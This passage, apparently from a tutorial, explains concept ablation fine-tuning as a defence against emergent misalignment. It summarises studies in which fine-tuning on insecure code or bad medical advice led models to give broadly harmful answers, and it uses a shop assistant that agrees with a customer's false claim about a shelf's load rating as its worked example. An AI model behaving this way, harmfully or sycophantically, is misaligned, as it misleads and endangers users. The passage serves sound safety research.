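Researchers can also limit side effects by ablating part of the model's activity during training. Unlike freezing, this lets every weight change, but training can't make use of the ablated part.

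The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. For example, after researchers trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, some of the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of such answers in the original experiment at about 20 percent of GPT-4o's responses.

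Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to prevent this kind of generalisation. It has four steps.

1. Find directions in the model's activations that might represent concepts. One way is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
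2. Inspect the directions and select those that represent an unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model with those directions removed from its activations. For a direction $u$ of length 1, replace each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u .$$

4. After training, stop the ablation and use the model normally.

Ablating the direction $u = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 2)$ gives $h' = (0, 2)$, which removes the signal along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is narrower than removing a component because it leaves the component's output in other directions intact. It is also broader, because many heads and neurons can write to the same direction and the ablation removes all their contributions to it.

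According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that these were the only two models tested, and that someone has to interpret the features separately for each model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt include a random control, which many studies of components lack. They trained a model on insecure code using low-rank adapters and removed one direction associated with misaligned answers throughout training. Misaligned responses fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4 percent, so the choice of direction mattered. The model still learned the coding task.

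### Why ablation during training differs from ablation afterwards

In a small study from December 2025, *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that setting four features to zero prevented a model from writing insecure code when done during fine-tuning, but not when done afterward. The model was fine-tuned on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". It then wrote insecure code 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent after training without the warnings and 16.7 percent before fine-tuning. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to find four features that were unusually active when a model wrote such code. With these features set to zero only after training, the rate was still 88 percent. Setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0 percent, with a modest loss on a general coding test.

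Enkhbayar's explanation for the first result is that training had spread the behaviour redundantly over several features and pathways, so the model could still write insecure code without these four. Ablation after training tests only what the finished weights do when part of the signal is missing, whereas ablation during training affects which weights the model ends up with. While $u$ is missing from the activations, changing its strength has no effect on the loss, so the gradient along it is zero and gradient descent can reduce the loss only in other ways.

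Suppose the furniture shop's training can improve apologies by strengthening a signal $u$ for agreeing with the customer, a signal $v$ for acknowledging the problem, or both. Both signals start at 0, the apology score is $u + v$, and training stops when the score reaches 2. Gradient descent raises both signals equally if training can change both. The assistant becomes more likely to agree that the shelf will hold 80 kilograms as $u$ grows.

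| Intervention | $u$ in use | $v$ in use | Apology score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ablate $u$ after training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate $u$ only during training | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 1 from $u$ only during training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Ablating $u$ after training removes the agreeableness along with half of the improvement in apologies. Ablating $u$ during training instead makes all of the improvement come from $v$, so the assistant apologises just as well and $u$ is still 0 when the ablation ends. The separation may be less clean in a real model, because the same weights often feed both signals and training that strengthens $v$ could also strengthen $u$.

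This explanation accounts for Casademunt's results better than for Enkhbayar's 0 percent. In Casademunt's emergent misalignment experiments, the unwanted behaviour was a side effect, and the model could learn the coding task without it. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the unwanted behaviour was writing the insecure code itself. If the training data still contained that code, the model should have learned it through other features. Enkhbayar reports no run with random features ablated, so the fall to 0 percent may not depend on which features were chosen. The main percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters.

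The last row of the table shows why pushing against an unwanted signal can make things worse. Training has to overcome the push to reach its goal, and the extra strength this gives the signal remains after the push ends. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar reversal in a model trained on bad medical advice. Steering it away from the misaligned direction during training raised misaligned responses from about 24% to about 50%, while pushes of the same size in random directions did not. They believe this is because, with openly harmful data, the direction was only one part of how the model fitted the examples. Yet removing the direction by projection, with the same data and training method, lowered misalignment. A projection sets the signal to zero however strong it becomes, so training can't overcome it as it can a fixed push.

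Ablation during training can also leave much of the problem in place. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ablated five directions while fine-tuning models on narrow data. This only modestly reduced the bias that the training left in their activations, and substantial bias persisted in every model. The choice of direction can itself cause side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) cites several studies in which steering a running model to change one behaviour also weakened its refusal of harmful requests.

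Some defences don't require finding a component or a direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, including steering with a direction for "evil" behaviour. Mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset worked best overall when the examples chosen were those that an aligned model and a misaligned one predicted most differently. The furniture shop could try something similar by adding conversations in which the assistant politely corrects a customer about a load rating. The training loss would then rise if the assistant began to agree with such mistakes, whichever components were responsible.
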